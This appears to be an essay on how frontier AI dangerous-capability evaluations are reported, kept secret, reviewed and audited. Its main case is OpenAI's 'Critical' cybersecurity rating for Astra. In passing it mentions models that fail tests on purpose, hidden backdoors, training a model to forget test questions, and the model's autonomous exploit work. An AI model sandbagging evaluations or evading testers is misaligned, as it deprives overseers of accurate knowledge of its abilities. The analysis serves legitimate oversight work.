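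Evaluation Cards, a paper from June 2026, describes software that Reuel and colleagues built to help readers compare one report with another. The software gathers published results automatically and traces each score to the exact part of the benchmark it came from. For example, a reader who sees that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on a well-known mathematics benchmark can find out that the figure is for the advanced section of one version of it. The software also flags missing settings, incomplete documentation and scores that aren't comparable, and shows whether a result came from the developer or from someone else. It has separate displays for researchers and for people working on policy.

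In the data, outsiders rarely confirm a result. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. The typical benchmark had about a tenth of the documentation the scheme asks for. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the developers had supplied virtually none of the settings needed to reproduce it, and the outsiders had supplied 16.6%.

Developers keep many dangerous-capability evaluations private, so Evaluation Cards are less useful for them than for ordinary benchmarks. The software can flag a score that comes only from the developer, but it can't supply a second measurement. It also relies on published material, so it can't show a pass mark that the developer never disclosed.

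### How OpenAI explained Astra's "Critical" rating

OpenAI explained its decision on Astra in three steps over four weeks. On 7 August, it said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, based on expert assessments and test results from the previous few days. It quoted the definition of that level and listed its new precautions, but it gave no scores and named no tests. This was reasonable for an urgent warning, since a full account would have taken time.

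A model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. Both concern hardened targets, which are strongly protected systems. The first also mentions zero-day exploits, attacks that use flaws unknown to the software's makers. OpenAI published some of the evidence on 1 September, when it said Astra had reached this level, and much more in the system card two days later. OpenAI doesn't state which evidence supports which condition, so the table pairs each condition with the results that seem most relevant to it.

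| Condition | Closest published evidence | What a reader can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Acting without human intervention, the model can find and build working zero-day exploits, at every level of severity, for many hardened critical systems in real use | Working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, plus zero-days in other products | How many systems count as "many", and how well protected these were |
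| The model can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal | Success at least once on 9 of 10 long attack scenarios | Whether the strategies were new and the targets hardened |

The most impressive evidence comes from OpenAI's own experts, who had Astra attack widely used software in a laboratory. They gave it a goal, the source code and standard tools, and let it run up to 64 subordinate agents, but they were not allowed to give it any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's protections. It broke into the core of the operating system within 12 hours.

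On 1 September OpenAI described the first target only as a hardened browser. According to the system card, the initial attack had worked on a version without some of the public release's protections. OpenAI's experts noticed this and asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. A strict reader might call that human intervention, but OpenAI could fairly reply that an attacker would have targeted the public release from the start, so the experts corrected a mistake in their own setup and gave Astra no help with the attack.

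Both conditions require success against hardened targets, which OpenAI's experts say they saw. A more serious difficulty is that OpenAI also reports that Irregular, an AI security company that tested Astra for it, "observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets", and that Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. Astra did solve 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases.

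The two findings may be compatible. Irregular may have used a stricter definition of "fully hardened", chosen harder products, or given Astra less time. Astra also had no access to the public internet in Irregular's tests, whereas OpenAI's experts let it search the web. Readers can't tell which of these explains the difference, because OpenAI withholds the names and configurations of its targets to protect systems that may still have the flaws. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a result that complicates its conclusion, but it doesn't explain how it weighed that result.

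The easiest result to quote, Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, is weaker evidence than it looks. ExploitBench is a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, so the test doesn't measure whether it can find unknown flaws. Astra may also have seen some of the flaws in training. On one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a newer set of 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. On this set, Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days.

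OpenAI gives a pass mark for every biology test but for none of these cyber tests, so readers don't know what results would have kept Astra at "High". This matters less than it would if OpenAI had ruled out "Critical" capability. OpenAI reports that Astra broke into two hardened systems, and if "Critical" is too severe a verdict, the main consequence is unnecessary protection. The determination is therefore easy to accept as a precaution, even though the published evidence doesn't clearly establish every part of either condition.

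In the same report, OpenAI found that Astra does not reach even the "High" level for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. On one of the tests behind this finding, Astra solved about 78% of 41 real problems that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI writes that this is below its threshold for "High", but the report's text doesn't give the threshold, so readers can't tell how narrowly Astra missed it. This finding deserves more suspicion because readers can't check the margin and the result spares OpenAI extra precautions.

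OpenAI has since updated the system card on three dates and keeps a log of the changes. On 9 September it added that finding no failures in its tests of Astra's behaviour doesn't prove the model is reliable, and it removed a confusing chart. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark, which it had run with the wrong configuration. None of the logged changes concerns the cyber determination. The log is useful because readers can see that a figure has changed, but it doesn't give the old health scores, so they can't tell from it how large the error was.

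### From the report to the headline

Most people will never read a system card and will hear only the label. OpenAI and Anthropic use different scales for their labels, and OpenAI's words mean different things in different fields, even though the labels look like points on a single scale.

| Label | What the model must be able to do | Latest verdict described here |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" in biology | Give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats | Astra: treated as "High" as a precaution |
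| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use known weapons | Claude Opus 5: reached |
| OpenAI, "Critical" in biology | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without people | Astra: not reached |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the world-leading specialist whom a well-resourced team would need for a new weapon | Claude Opus 5: not reached |
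| OpenAI, "Critical" in cybersecurity | Meet either of the two conditions above | Astra: reached |

"High" in biology and CB-1 describe similar abilities, but the names don't show this. "High" and "Critical" are levels of capability, which OpenAI assesses before taking its safeguards into account, though they sound like levels of risk. A "Critical" model behind strong safeguards may be less dangerous to the public than a "High" model without them. People are less likely to misread CB-1 in this way, but only because they can't tell what it means without looking it up.

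Some of the meaning is lost in the system card itself, before any journalist reports on it. In the biology section, OpenAI writes that it is "treating" Astra as "High" as a precaution, but in the introduction to the same chapter it writes that Astra "reaches" that level. The second wording presents a decision made under uncertainty as a finding about the model.

The cyber threshold changed in a similar way. In *Safety overview* (2026), the summary it published at launch, OpenAI said that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The formal condition is "without human intervention", which is stricter. A model that needed a person's help at every third step would fit the summary's description but not meet the formal condition. The summary also omits the alternative condition about complete attacks and the requirement that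 the exploits cover all severity levels. It does include the qualification that Astra needs "the right tools and access".

Headlines are shorter still. Reuters reported the August notice under the headline "OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra". The word "possible" preserves OpenAI's uncertainty, but the headline replaces "capability" with "risk", and "critical" reads as an ordinary adjective rather than the name of a level that OpenAI defined. Help Net Security's headline, "OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities", was closer to the notice without being longer. Neither had room for the two conditions, and a reader of either might not realise that OpenAI itself had set the threshold and judged the model.

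By September a reader also needed to know which version of Astra the evidence applied to. OpenAI noted beside its benchmark results that they reflected the access it gives to approved security workers, not the model's default settings. A reader who saw only the word "Critical" might assume that any ChatGPT subscriber could now break into a hardened browser. OpenAI's assurance that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk" is another judgement by the company, but a reader who saw nothing else might assume that the danger had passed.

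Experiments would be needed to find out how far people misunderstand these labels. Evaluation Cards drew on interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, who know more than the general public. A researcher could show one group of ordinary readers only the word "Critical", a second group OpenAI's one-sentence explanation, and a third group the two conditions along with Irregular's findings. The researcher could then ask all three groups what Astra can do, who can use those abilities, and who decided that the model was "Critical".

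## What is kept secret and how it can still be checked

OpenAI had a good reason not to name the products Astra broke into, but it is less clear why it left out the threshold Astra missed on its test of AI research problems. Companies and evaluators might withhold details of an evaluation for four reasons, the last of which is never a good one.

| Reason | What it can justify withholding | What an outsider can look for |
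|---|---|---|
| The information is hazardous | Dangerous questions and answers, working methods of attack | Specialists with no stake in the result have read the material and agree |
| Later models could train on the test | Questions and answers, while the test is in use | The evaluator still publishes the score, the pass mark and the number of questions |
| The details are commercially confidential | Training methods, unreleased products | The company shows the details to a reviewer who promises confidentiality |
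| The result is unwelcome | Nothing | The company publishes the same kind of detail when the result is good |

The danger of the information usually justifies keeping a method secret, but not a finding. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that a version of the model without refusals reliably got DNA designs past a commercial screening algorithm. It adds that the method is already known and would be inconvenient in practice, but doesn't describe it.

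Commercial secrecy justifies keeping details from competitors, but not from a reviewer bound to confidentiality. A company can also show that a secret method is good without revealing it. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a 2024 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, suggests that a company unwilling to describe its testing software should run the same model with the best public software and compare the results. If the model does worse with the company's own software, the elicitation was weak, meaning the tests did not bring out the model's full abilities.

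Hiding unwelcome results can make the published ones worthless. Suppose a dangerous model has a one in ten chance of looking safe on a good test. If a developer runs five independent tests like this, there is a 41% chance that at least one will look reassuring, and the developer can publish that and hide the rest. An outsider can look for gaps, such as a test that a company reported for three models in a row but not for the fourth. But a gap isn't proof of wrongdoing, because sometimes the result makes a detail dangerous to publish.

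### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts the details of biological evaluations into tiers by who should see them. It reflects the member companies' early thinking after discussions with experts. An asterisk marks details whose tier may depend on the evaluation's result.

| Tier | Who sees it | What belongs in it |
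|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, field, general method, participants' background and limitations; the models tested\*, example tasks\*, method of analysis\* and main findings\*; full methods and results for public benchmarks |
| 2 | Trusted experts, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models\*, detailed methods, detailed analysis and interpretation\*, and how testers enhanced the model's abilities\* |
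| 3 | Those who need it to act, such as the developer, the evaluator and sometimes the government | Specific vulnerabilities\*, training data, private test sets |

The tiers are deliberately cautious, and information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this will do no harm. The drawback is that Tier 2 contains much of what readers need to understand how a developer got from a score to a verdict. One item in Tier 2 is how developers enhanced a model for testing. Many of the experts wanted this published, as STREAM also asks, but there was no consensus. The Frontier Model Forum suggests publishing a rough account instead, such as the number of hours spent.

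Companies have sometimes published less than the tiers allow. The document recommends that a report on a benchmark include one example question, with any hazardous details blacked out. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined included an example question, although all three companies that published them belong to the Forum.

The asterisks cause the most trouble for outsiders. If a test shows that a model has a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk, the Forum would not name the model. That is sensible while the weakness exists, but it also gives a company with an embarrassing result a respectable reason to say nothing. The Forum mentions that such information could be released once the developer has fixed the problem, or after a set time such as 12 months. A firm deadline would help outsiders a good deal, because a company could then only delay the release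 of an embarrassing result.

Some of the experts wanted more openness whenever a developer claims that its model *lacks* a capability. Outsiders have more need to check such a claim, and the model's answers will probably contain less that is dangerous. This is a good argument for publishing the model's failed attempts, but a weaker one for publishing the test, because the answer key helps an attacker just as much however badly the model did.

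### Canada's case for openness

Canada's AI safety institute starts from the opposite default in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED). The paper tells evaluators to maximise transparency and justify exceptions. UK AISI calls the paper "a case for maximum transparency". At a minimum, evaluators should disclose the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits and uncertainty of the result, and any conflicts of interest.

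The institute lists three things to withhold: datasets with dangerous contents, insights that would help criminals, gained from attacking a model's safeguards, and test questions that later models might train on. Commercial confidentiality isn't on the list. When evaluators can't release a dataset, they should explain how they made and checked it, and possibly publish synthetic examples. Like the Forum, the institute separates the public from trusted bodies such as governments, and from the developer, who may need details of vulnerabilities to fix them.

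So the two documents largely agree about the most dangerous material. They differ over information that is more detailed than a headline score but falls short of a recipe, such as why a particular measure suits the threat. The Canadian institute would normally publish this, since readers can't otherwise tell what the score means. The Forum would often share the details only with trusted experts. The Canadian default seems better for explanations of a verdict, because an evaluator can usually explain why a score is reassuring without explaining how to make a virus. But the institute leaves the decision to evaluators and doesn't say what happens when a developer objects.

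### Who draws the line

In some arrangements the developer decides what is kept secret. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot that let companies redact or anonymise any of their non-public information. Companies could also leave silently at any point before approving what METR would publish. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was "a subjective judgment call". It still considered these terms an improvement on earlier arrangements, under which certain reports needed the companies' approval.

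SecureBio keeps more of the decision for itself. It shows developers its reports before publication so they can point out confidential business information, but they may not redact results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. The rule does less to keep context public, because a developer could still argue that an awkward detail about how it prepared the model for testing was a trade secret.

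SecureBio decides what is hazardous by consulting people from universities, civil society and governments, by using its own list, or both. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes the list, which contains 398 requests that a model should refuse from ordinary users. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote these requests and another 144 that a model should answer, and the reviewers of each request had to agree on it. Having such a list before a test makes it harder to call something hazardous just because the result is inconvenient.

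The list has limits as a neutral standard. Although RAND and other organisations helped develop the categories, SecureBio staff wrote it. They admit that experts had to judge subjectively where the danger begins. Several AI companies helped fund the work, though the paper says that funders had no role in the contents. Outsiders have to request access from SecureBio before they can check whether a redaction follows the list. Marshall and colleagues withhold the name of one dangerous topic on which most of the 52 models they tested answered every question. They report the failure, so readers know that the gap exists but can't find out how to exploit it.

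*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, by four Oxford computer scientists (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), proposes that researchers submitting conference papers request public, controlled or restricted disclosure for each safety claim. Reviewers could challenge the choice and would have the final say. In the controlled tier, a panel of five to seven academics and staff of government institutes would read the secret evidence and publish a statement on whether it was adequate. If even the panel can't see the evidence, researchers could include the claim as context but couldn't use it to show that a model is below a threshold.

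The Forum's tiers determine who may see the evidence, while the Oxford proposal also determines what a developer may claim if nobody sees it, which removes much of the reward for unnecessary secrecy. But the proposal would apply only to NeurIPS submissions, and developers usually announce their verdicts in system cards. Vishwarupe and colleagues also worry that companies could capture the panel, because few people are qualified to sit on it and some of them have worked with the developers. They would bar anyone who had collaborated with the developer in the previous five years.

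### A test that no outsider may read

Suppose an evaluator gives a new model 200 questions about making a dangerous virus. The model answers 36 correctly, or 18%, well below the pass mark of 40%, and the evaluator announces that the model lacks the dangerous capability. The questions and answers together amount to a manual, so no outsider may read them. Evaluators have four ways to make such a result more credible.

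**Private holdout tasks.** The evaluator shows the developer 160 of the questions, shares the other 40 with nobody, and compares the model's scores on the two sets. SecureBio does this regularly. It also plants canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that reveal whether a test has leaked, and withholds the answers to the questions it shares. It gives developers only summary scores, so that they can't train a model for particular tasks.

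Evaluators usually worry that training on the test will raise a score, but when a low score is the evidence that a model is safe, the greater worry is that the developer could have trained the model to forget or refuse the questions it was shown. Researchers have already used WMDP-Bio, a set of hazardous biology questions, as a target for removing knowledge from models. Say the invented model got 19 of the 160 shared questions right (12%) and 17 of the 40 private ones (43%). Its overall score would still be 18%, but it would have reached the pass mark on the questions the developer had never seen.

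A holdout can't detect small differences, since with sets of these sizes a gap of up to about 13 points could easily be due to chance. It also can't show that the questions measure the right ability, and it may not reveal a model that fails on purpose, because the model may fail both sets. The public must take the evaluator's word that the private questions exist, are as hard as the others, and stayed private. If the model runs on the developer's computers, keeping the questions private also depends on the developer not recording them.

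**A random sample.** The evaluator numbers its 200 questions and deposits the list with somebody else, who draws ten at random for publication. Without the deposit, the evaluator could publish its ten best. If independent biologists find no fault with the ten, up to about a quarter of the 200 could still be faulty, at 95% confidence. The evaluator has to replace the published questions, because later models may train on them.

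This method fails if every question is too dangerous to print. If 60 of the 200 were safe to print, a random draw of ten would include about three of them, and these would probably reveal the least about the dangerous skill. AI Lab Watch proposes publishing a small "semirandom" subset, with transcripts of the model's answers. The evaluator should at least say how many of the drawn questions it held back.

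**Sharing the whole test.** The evaluator gives everything, including the answers, to a government institute or a competing evaluator, which checks whether the questions fit the threat, runs the test with its own tools, and tries it on other models. If a model that experts consider far more capable also scores 18%, something is wrong with the test. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* similarly proposes that outside organisations run companies' internal tests on many models while keeping the questions private.

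Letting someone other than the evaluator read the questions does more than the other methods to answer the main doubt. It requires an exception to the rule that no outsider may read the test, but a much smaller one than publishing the test would. Having two evaluators doesn't guarantee this check. OpenAI listed both SecureBio and the US government's AI centre as outside evaluators of GPT-5.5's biological abilities, but that doesn't mean either checked the other's questions. A rival evaluator has a motive to find mistakes, though it may share the first evaluator's habits. A government has less commercial interest in the verdict, but it may have political reasons to keep quiet.

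Someone with access to the full report can compare it with the public version and say whether the missing parts matter. SecureBio promises to state whether its own redactions materially affect its conclusions. As an outside reviewer, METR (2025) read both versions of an Anthropic risk report and found the redactions justified on balance. Anthropic also gave METR the unredacted version of a later report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

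For the secret virus test, the promise that redactions don't affect the conclusion would be misleading, even if sincere. The evaluator's verdict might be the same in the redacted and unredacted reports, but the public can't reach that verdict without seeing the questions. It would be more useful for the evaluator to say who else had read the questions and whether that reader found anything that weakened the verdict.

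### What the public can conclude

A secret result is still some evidence. Suppose a member of the public thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has the dangerous capability, and then hears an announcement that it scored below the pass mark. A dangerous model would score below the mark one time in ten on a good test and nine times in ten on a useless one. A harmless model would do so nine times in ten on either test. Her new estimate should therefore depend on how far she trusts the test.

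| Her confidence that the test is good | Chance that the model is dangerous, after the result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 100% | 5% |

If she knows only that an evaluator ran a secret test, 50% confidence may be too high. A holdout comparison should raise her confidence somewhat, because it makes one kind of manipulation less likely. If a government institute has read every question and approves of the test, she might reasonably be 90% confident, but then she relies on the institute's competence and honesty as well as the evaluator's. If nobody else has read the test, she can conclude that the evaluator believes the model is safe, but she has little reason beyond the evaluator's reputation to believe it herself.

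Readers can judge a reviewer partly by whether it ever disagrees with the companies that give it confidential information. Anthropic gave METR non-public material to review its argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. In the review, published in May 2026, METR wrote that it did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported this conclusion (METR, 2026).

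## Whether outsiders can check the evaluations

METR based its disagreement with Anthropic on a review of the company's evidence. Outsiders can also repeat a developer's test, run a different one, or audit the company. These checks test different claims, so a developer that announces "independent experts checked our evaluation" tells readers little unless it also says what the experts did.

### Four checks on one study

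In the invented developer's uplift study, the model would reach the threshold if half of the volunteers who had it succeeded. Only 12 of the 30 did, so the developer announced that its model was below the threshold.

| Check | Claim it tests | What it might find | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the test | This test gives this result | New volunteers do much better | The pass mark is too high |
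| Running a different test | The model lacks the ability | Volunteers succeed at another procedure, or with better tools | The developer misreported its own study |
| Reviewing the evidence | The evidence supports the verdict | The study was too small, and nobody justified the pass mark | Results that the developer left out |
| Auditing the organisation | The company did what it says and disclosed what matters | The company ran three studies and reported one | A danger that nobody at the company has noticed |

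If the true success rate with the model is 40%, an exact repeat with 30 new volunteers would again produce a success rate below half about 82% of the time. The developer could then truthfully say that an independent team had replicated its finding, although the replication would have the same small sample and arbitrary pass mark. Repeating a test can guard against accidents and fabrication, and takes little effort when a computer does the marking, but it doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing.

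Outsiders can discover things the developer never measured by running a different test. After OpenAI gave a limited group of organisations access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, SecureBio gave the model the requests on its BioTIER list. Sol refused 66% of the high-risk requests, whereas the best models refuse over 90%. Repeating a capability test would not have shown this. SecureBio's biologists also put questions to a version of Sol without refusals, and judged that it gave experts meaningful help but still needed human judgement.

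SecureBio chose its own methods for these tests, though OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model. The advice was probably useful, since OpenAI knows the model best, but if OpenAI had overlooked a better technique, SecureBio might have overlooked it too. An outside test can also run into the same obstacles as the developer's. In a protein-design exercise, Sol matched or beat every other model on each task it attempted, but it refused the highest-level planning steps, so the result doesn't show how well it can plan.

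Reviewers can catch bad reasoning without using the model, as METR did. But they work from what the company gives them. Only an auditor who can look through the company's records and question its staff has a good chance of finding studies the company didn't report.

For now, companies mostly decide which of these checks take place. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how member firms use outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement their own expertise. Repeat tests, new tests and reviews can all serve these purposes. An assessment could also aim to find out whether a company has told the truth about itself, but the company has less reason to pay for that.

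### What evaluators get to see

All four checks depend on access. The EU's Code of Practice tells companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access that would make it more precise, each including everything in the one before.

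| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Questions and answers, the model's written reasoning, a version without refusals, filters that evaluators can switch off | Further training on the evaluators' own data, the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word | Full access to the model's internal states, and more control over its training |
| Information | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, details of safeguards, the company's assertions about its own tests | A detailed description of how the company tested the model | Full internal reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data |
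| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Errors that remain likely | Missing abilities that are rare, hidden or hard to prompt | Missing abilities that survive further training unseen; relying on a wrong account of the company's tests | Choosing the wrong task; missing records that the company withheld |

An evaluator with AL1 access can look for dangerous abilities only by prompting the model. Suppose a model gives the correct one-word answer to a dangerous question 1% of the time. If she asks 100 times, there is a 37% chance that she never sees the correct answer. With AL2 access, she can read its probability after asking once. This works less well for long answers, because a model can word the same instructions in many ways. But AL2 also lets her train the model on examples of the task, which may reveal an ability that prompting did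 not.

With AL3 access, evaluators can inspect what happens inside the model as it answers. Researchers have used such methods on openly available models to find dangerous abilities that questioning missed. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried them on a closed commercial model by January 2026. AL3 would also let evaluators check the company's claims against its records. When METR evaluated GPT-5, for example, OpenAI assured METR that its findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results, but METR would have needed to see those results to confirm this.

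Evaluators can make mistakes at any level of access. Even someone who can examine every number in a model may test it with a laboratory exercise that has little to do with a real attack.

The three levels also require nearly the same amount of time, far more than evaluators usually get. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to the Code's "best practice", which depends on what providers accept. Judging by these examples, providers have not accepted the 20 days that AL1 requires. An evaluator could therefore have AL2 access to the model but too little time to meet AL1.

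Better access can partly make up for a lack of time. If evaluators can see the model's output probabilities, they need fewer runs to get a precise score. More information helps less, since a team with four days won't read a thousand pages of transcripts. A backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves) is hard to find by questioning the model alone, however much time or documentation evaluators have.

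Companies have reasons to hesitate about giving outsiders this access. An outsider can use a model's probabilities to work out details of its design, and a malicious evaluator could use a version without refusals to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several developers may also unintentionally pass one company's know-how to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can largely manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts and showing the most sensitive documents only on site. They consider AL2 clearly feasible.

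That seems right for most of AL2, because companies have already granted much of it at some point. OpenAI has let customers train its models on their own data and see word probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown British and American government testers details of how their safeguards work. Companies rarely give outsiders time to test before a release.

### How much confidence an audit justifies

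The access levels AL1 to AL3 describe what access an evaluator had to a model, but not how far to trust the evaluator's conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | What the auditors depend on | Whether it is possible now |
|---|---|---|
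| AAL-1 | Largely what the company tells them, mostly about one system | Yes; this is the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's statements, with a broader view of the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions than AAL-2 | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

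*Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a summary of the proposal, explains that an AAL-2 audit would reveal negligence, cherry-picked results and differences between a company's policies and its behaviour. AAL-4 would take years of continuous auditing with access to all internal information.

Brundage and colleagues place present practice at AAL-1 at best, and many outside assessments presumably fall below that. If auditors start to catch cherry-picking only at AAL-2, even today's best outside assessment may not reveal that a company ran five tests and published only the most reassuring result. Readers still have to assume that the company was honest about what it left out, though that may be a fair assumption about a particular company.

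Under the proposal, auditors would look at dangerous capabilities and also at unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI. They would examine the company as a whole, because a model can cause harm before anyone outside has used it. If a developer tested a model thoroughly before release but had let its own staff use it for two months without safeguards, a check on the release evaluation alone would miss the internal use.

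Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds, and to treat it as out of date once those conditions change. For example, if a company replaces a model's filters after an auditor has approved its safeguards, nobody should keep citing that approval.

Many of the proposal's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or would get more work if audits spread, including METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI. They have an interest in concluding that more auditing is needed. But their description of current practice doesn't flatter evaluators, since it implies that evaluators can't yet do the job properly.

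### The evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have also set conditions for their own work. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published *AEF-1: Minimum operating conditions for independent third party AI evaluations* in 2025. Its 26 authors include METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and the Forum's chair, Conrad Stosz of the research non-profit Transluce. Several evaluation organisations have adopted it voluntarily, including SecureBio, which helped develop it.

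The AEF-1 standard requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. It also recommends that evaluators receive, where relevant, the model's standing instructions, information about its training, the developer's own test results and any known vulnerabilities. If users can train the model further, evaluators should be able to do so too. SecureBio has published how it meets the standard.

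| Subject in AEF-1 | What SecureBio does |
|---|---|
| Access and resources | Requests versions without filters or safety training, and says publicly if its access was insufficient |
| Conflicts of interest | Takes money from some companies to cover its costs, never on condition of a particular result, and discloses whether it was paid |
| Autonomy | Chooses its methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports |
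| Disclosure | Reports the tests, settings, model versions and access period, and how any shortage probably affected its judgement |
| Sensitive information | Withholds hazardous details and protected intellectual property, and says whether this affects its conclusions |

SecureBio can keep most of these promises on its own. It can refuse a fee that depends on the result, write its own report and publish corrections. But it can only ask for access, because the developer decides which versions to share and for how long. SecureBio's adoption of AEF-1 doesn't commit the developer to anything.

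The word "sufficient" also leaves the evaluator to judge whether it got enough, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to judge generously. The one-party problem therefore applies to evaluators too, because they wrote the standard, apply it to themselves and report how well they did. The problem is milder here because readers can compare the disclosure with the standard, but nobody checks that the disclosure is accurate.

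### Four days with Astra

SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to. NPR reports that SecureBio made the shortfall public in a disclosure under the AEF-1 standard. The disclosure notes that, according to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

Five months earlier, SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for six weekdays, from 2 to 9 April, so the stronger model was tested for less time.

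Limited testing time matters more for a conclusion that a model lacks a capability than for a conclusion that it has one. Four days are enough to run existing automated tests, and a high score is informative even if the evaluators had little time. More testing would therefore probably not have changed OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as "High" in biology. But OpenAI also concluded that Astra was not "Critical" in that field. Support for a negative conclusion like this comes from building new tests, fixing the ones that break and trying again with better tools, and a team with four days has little time for that. OpenAI had its own evidence for the conclusion, but SecureBio's short assessment could add little to it.

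SecureBio's experience is common. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, and that he expects this to get worse.

AEF-1 constrained SecureBio a little, even though SecureBio could miss the 20 days and simply say so. Without that disclosure, the public might never have learned of the four days, which OpenAI's system card leaves out. AEF-1 did not constrain OpenAI. SecureBio hadn't broken a rule, because AEF-1 only calls 20 days "often necessary". That wording makes some sense for a minor update, which may need only a few days, but it would suit Astra less well.

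Britain's corporate governance code works in a similar way. A listed company may depart from its detailed provisions if it explains why, and shareholders who dislike the explanation can vote against the directors. Evaluators have no equivalent of the shareholders, since few customers will stop using a model because its biology testers had only four days. The European Commission could object under the Code of Practice, which has its own 20-day guideline, but no American authority can.

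If an evaluator refused to work under such conditions, OpenAI could hire somebody else or nobody, and the public would lose a useful test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can nearly dictate terms. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

Evaluators could still do more by themselves. AEF-1 could let an evaluator with less time than the standard recommends report what the model did, but not claim that the model lacks a capability. Barnett and Thiergart proposed a similar limit for developers who can't justify their assumptions. The evaluator would keep its access and the public would still get the results. The developer would lose only an outsider's assurance that the model lacks the capability, which four days of testing can't support.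 The rule would work better if every major evaluator adopted it, because otherwise developers could favour those still willing to give that assurance.

### Independence of money, people and judgement

An evaluator is financially independent if it would lose little money by displeasing a developer. It is personally independent if the people doing the work have no close ties to the developer's staff, and analytically independent if it chooses its methods and publishes its conclusions without needing the developer's approval. An organisation can have one kind of independence and lack another, as METR and Accenture do.

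| Kind of independence | METR | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | Takes no payment from AI companies, but gets early access and free use of their products | Anthropic funds the work, and Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses |
| Personal | Shares a research centre with some AI company staff; some of its own staff have close relationships with such people | Evaluators will work inside the company |
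| Analytic | Controls its methods, but depends on companies for access | No agreed standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they report |

METR acknowledges in its own disclosures, as reported by NPR, that getting access to unreleased models, and using products without paying for all the computing power, gives it an incentive to keep up "a cordial relationship with AI companies". This is a form of financial dependence even though the companies don't pay METR, because a company that stopped cooperating would take away much of what METR studies.

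METR also disclosed that some staff and collaborators on the project had close personal relationships with people at AI companies. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that balances "required skills and potential bias". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

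Despite these ties, METR has published conclusions unfavorable to companies. It publicly called Anthropic's case on Claude Opus 4.6 inadequate, and it refused to call any of its own measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol robust. This is decent but incomplete evidence that METR's analysis is independent. Readers can't see whether METR softened any criticisms before publication, and companies in its pilot could leave without the public being told before they approved what METR would publish.

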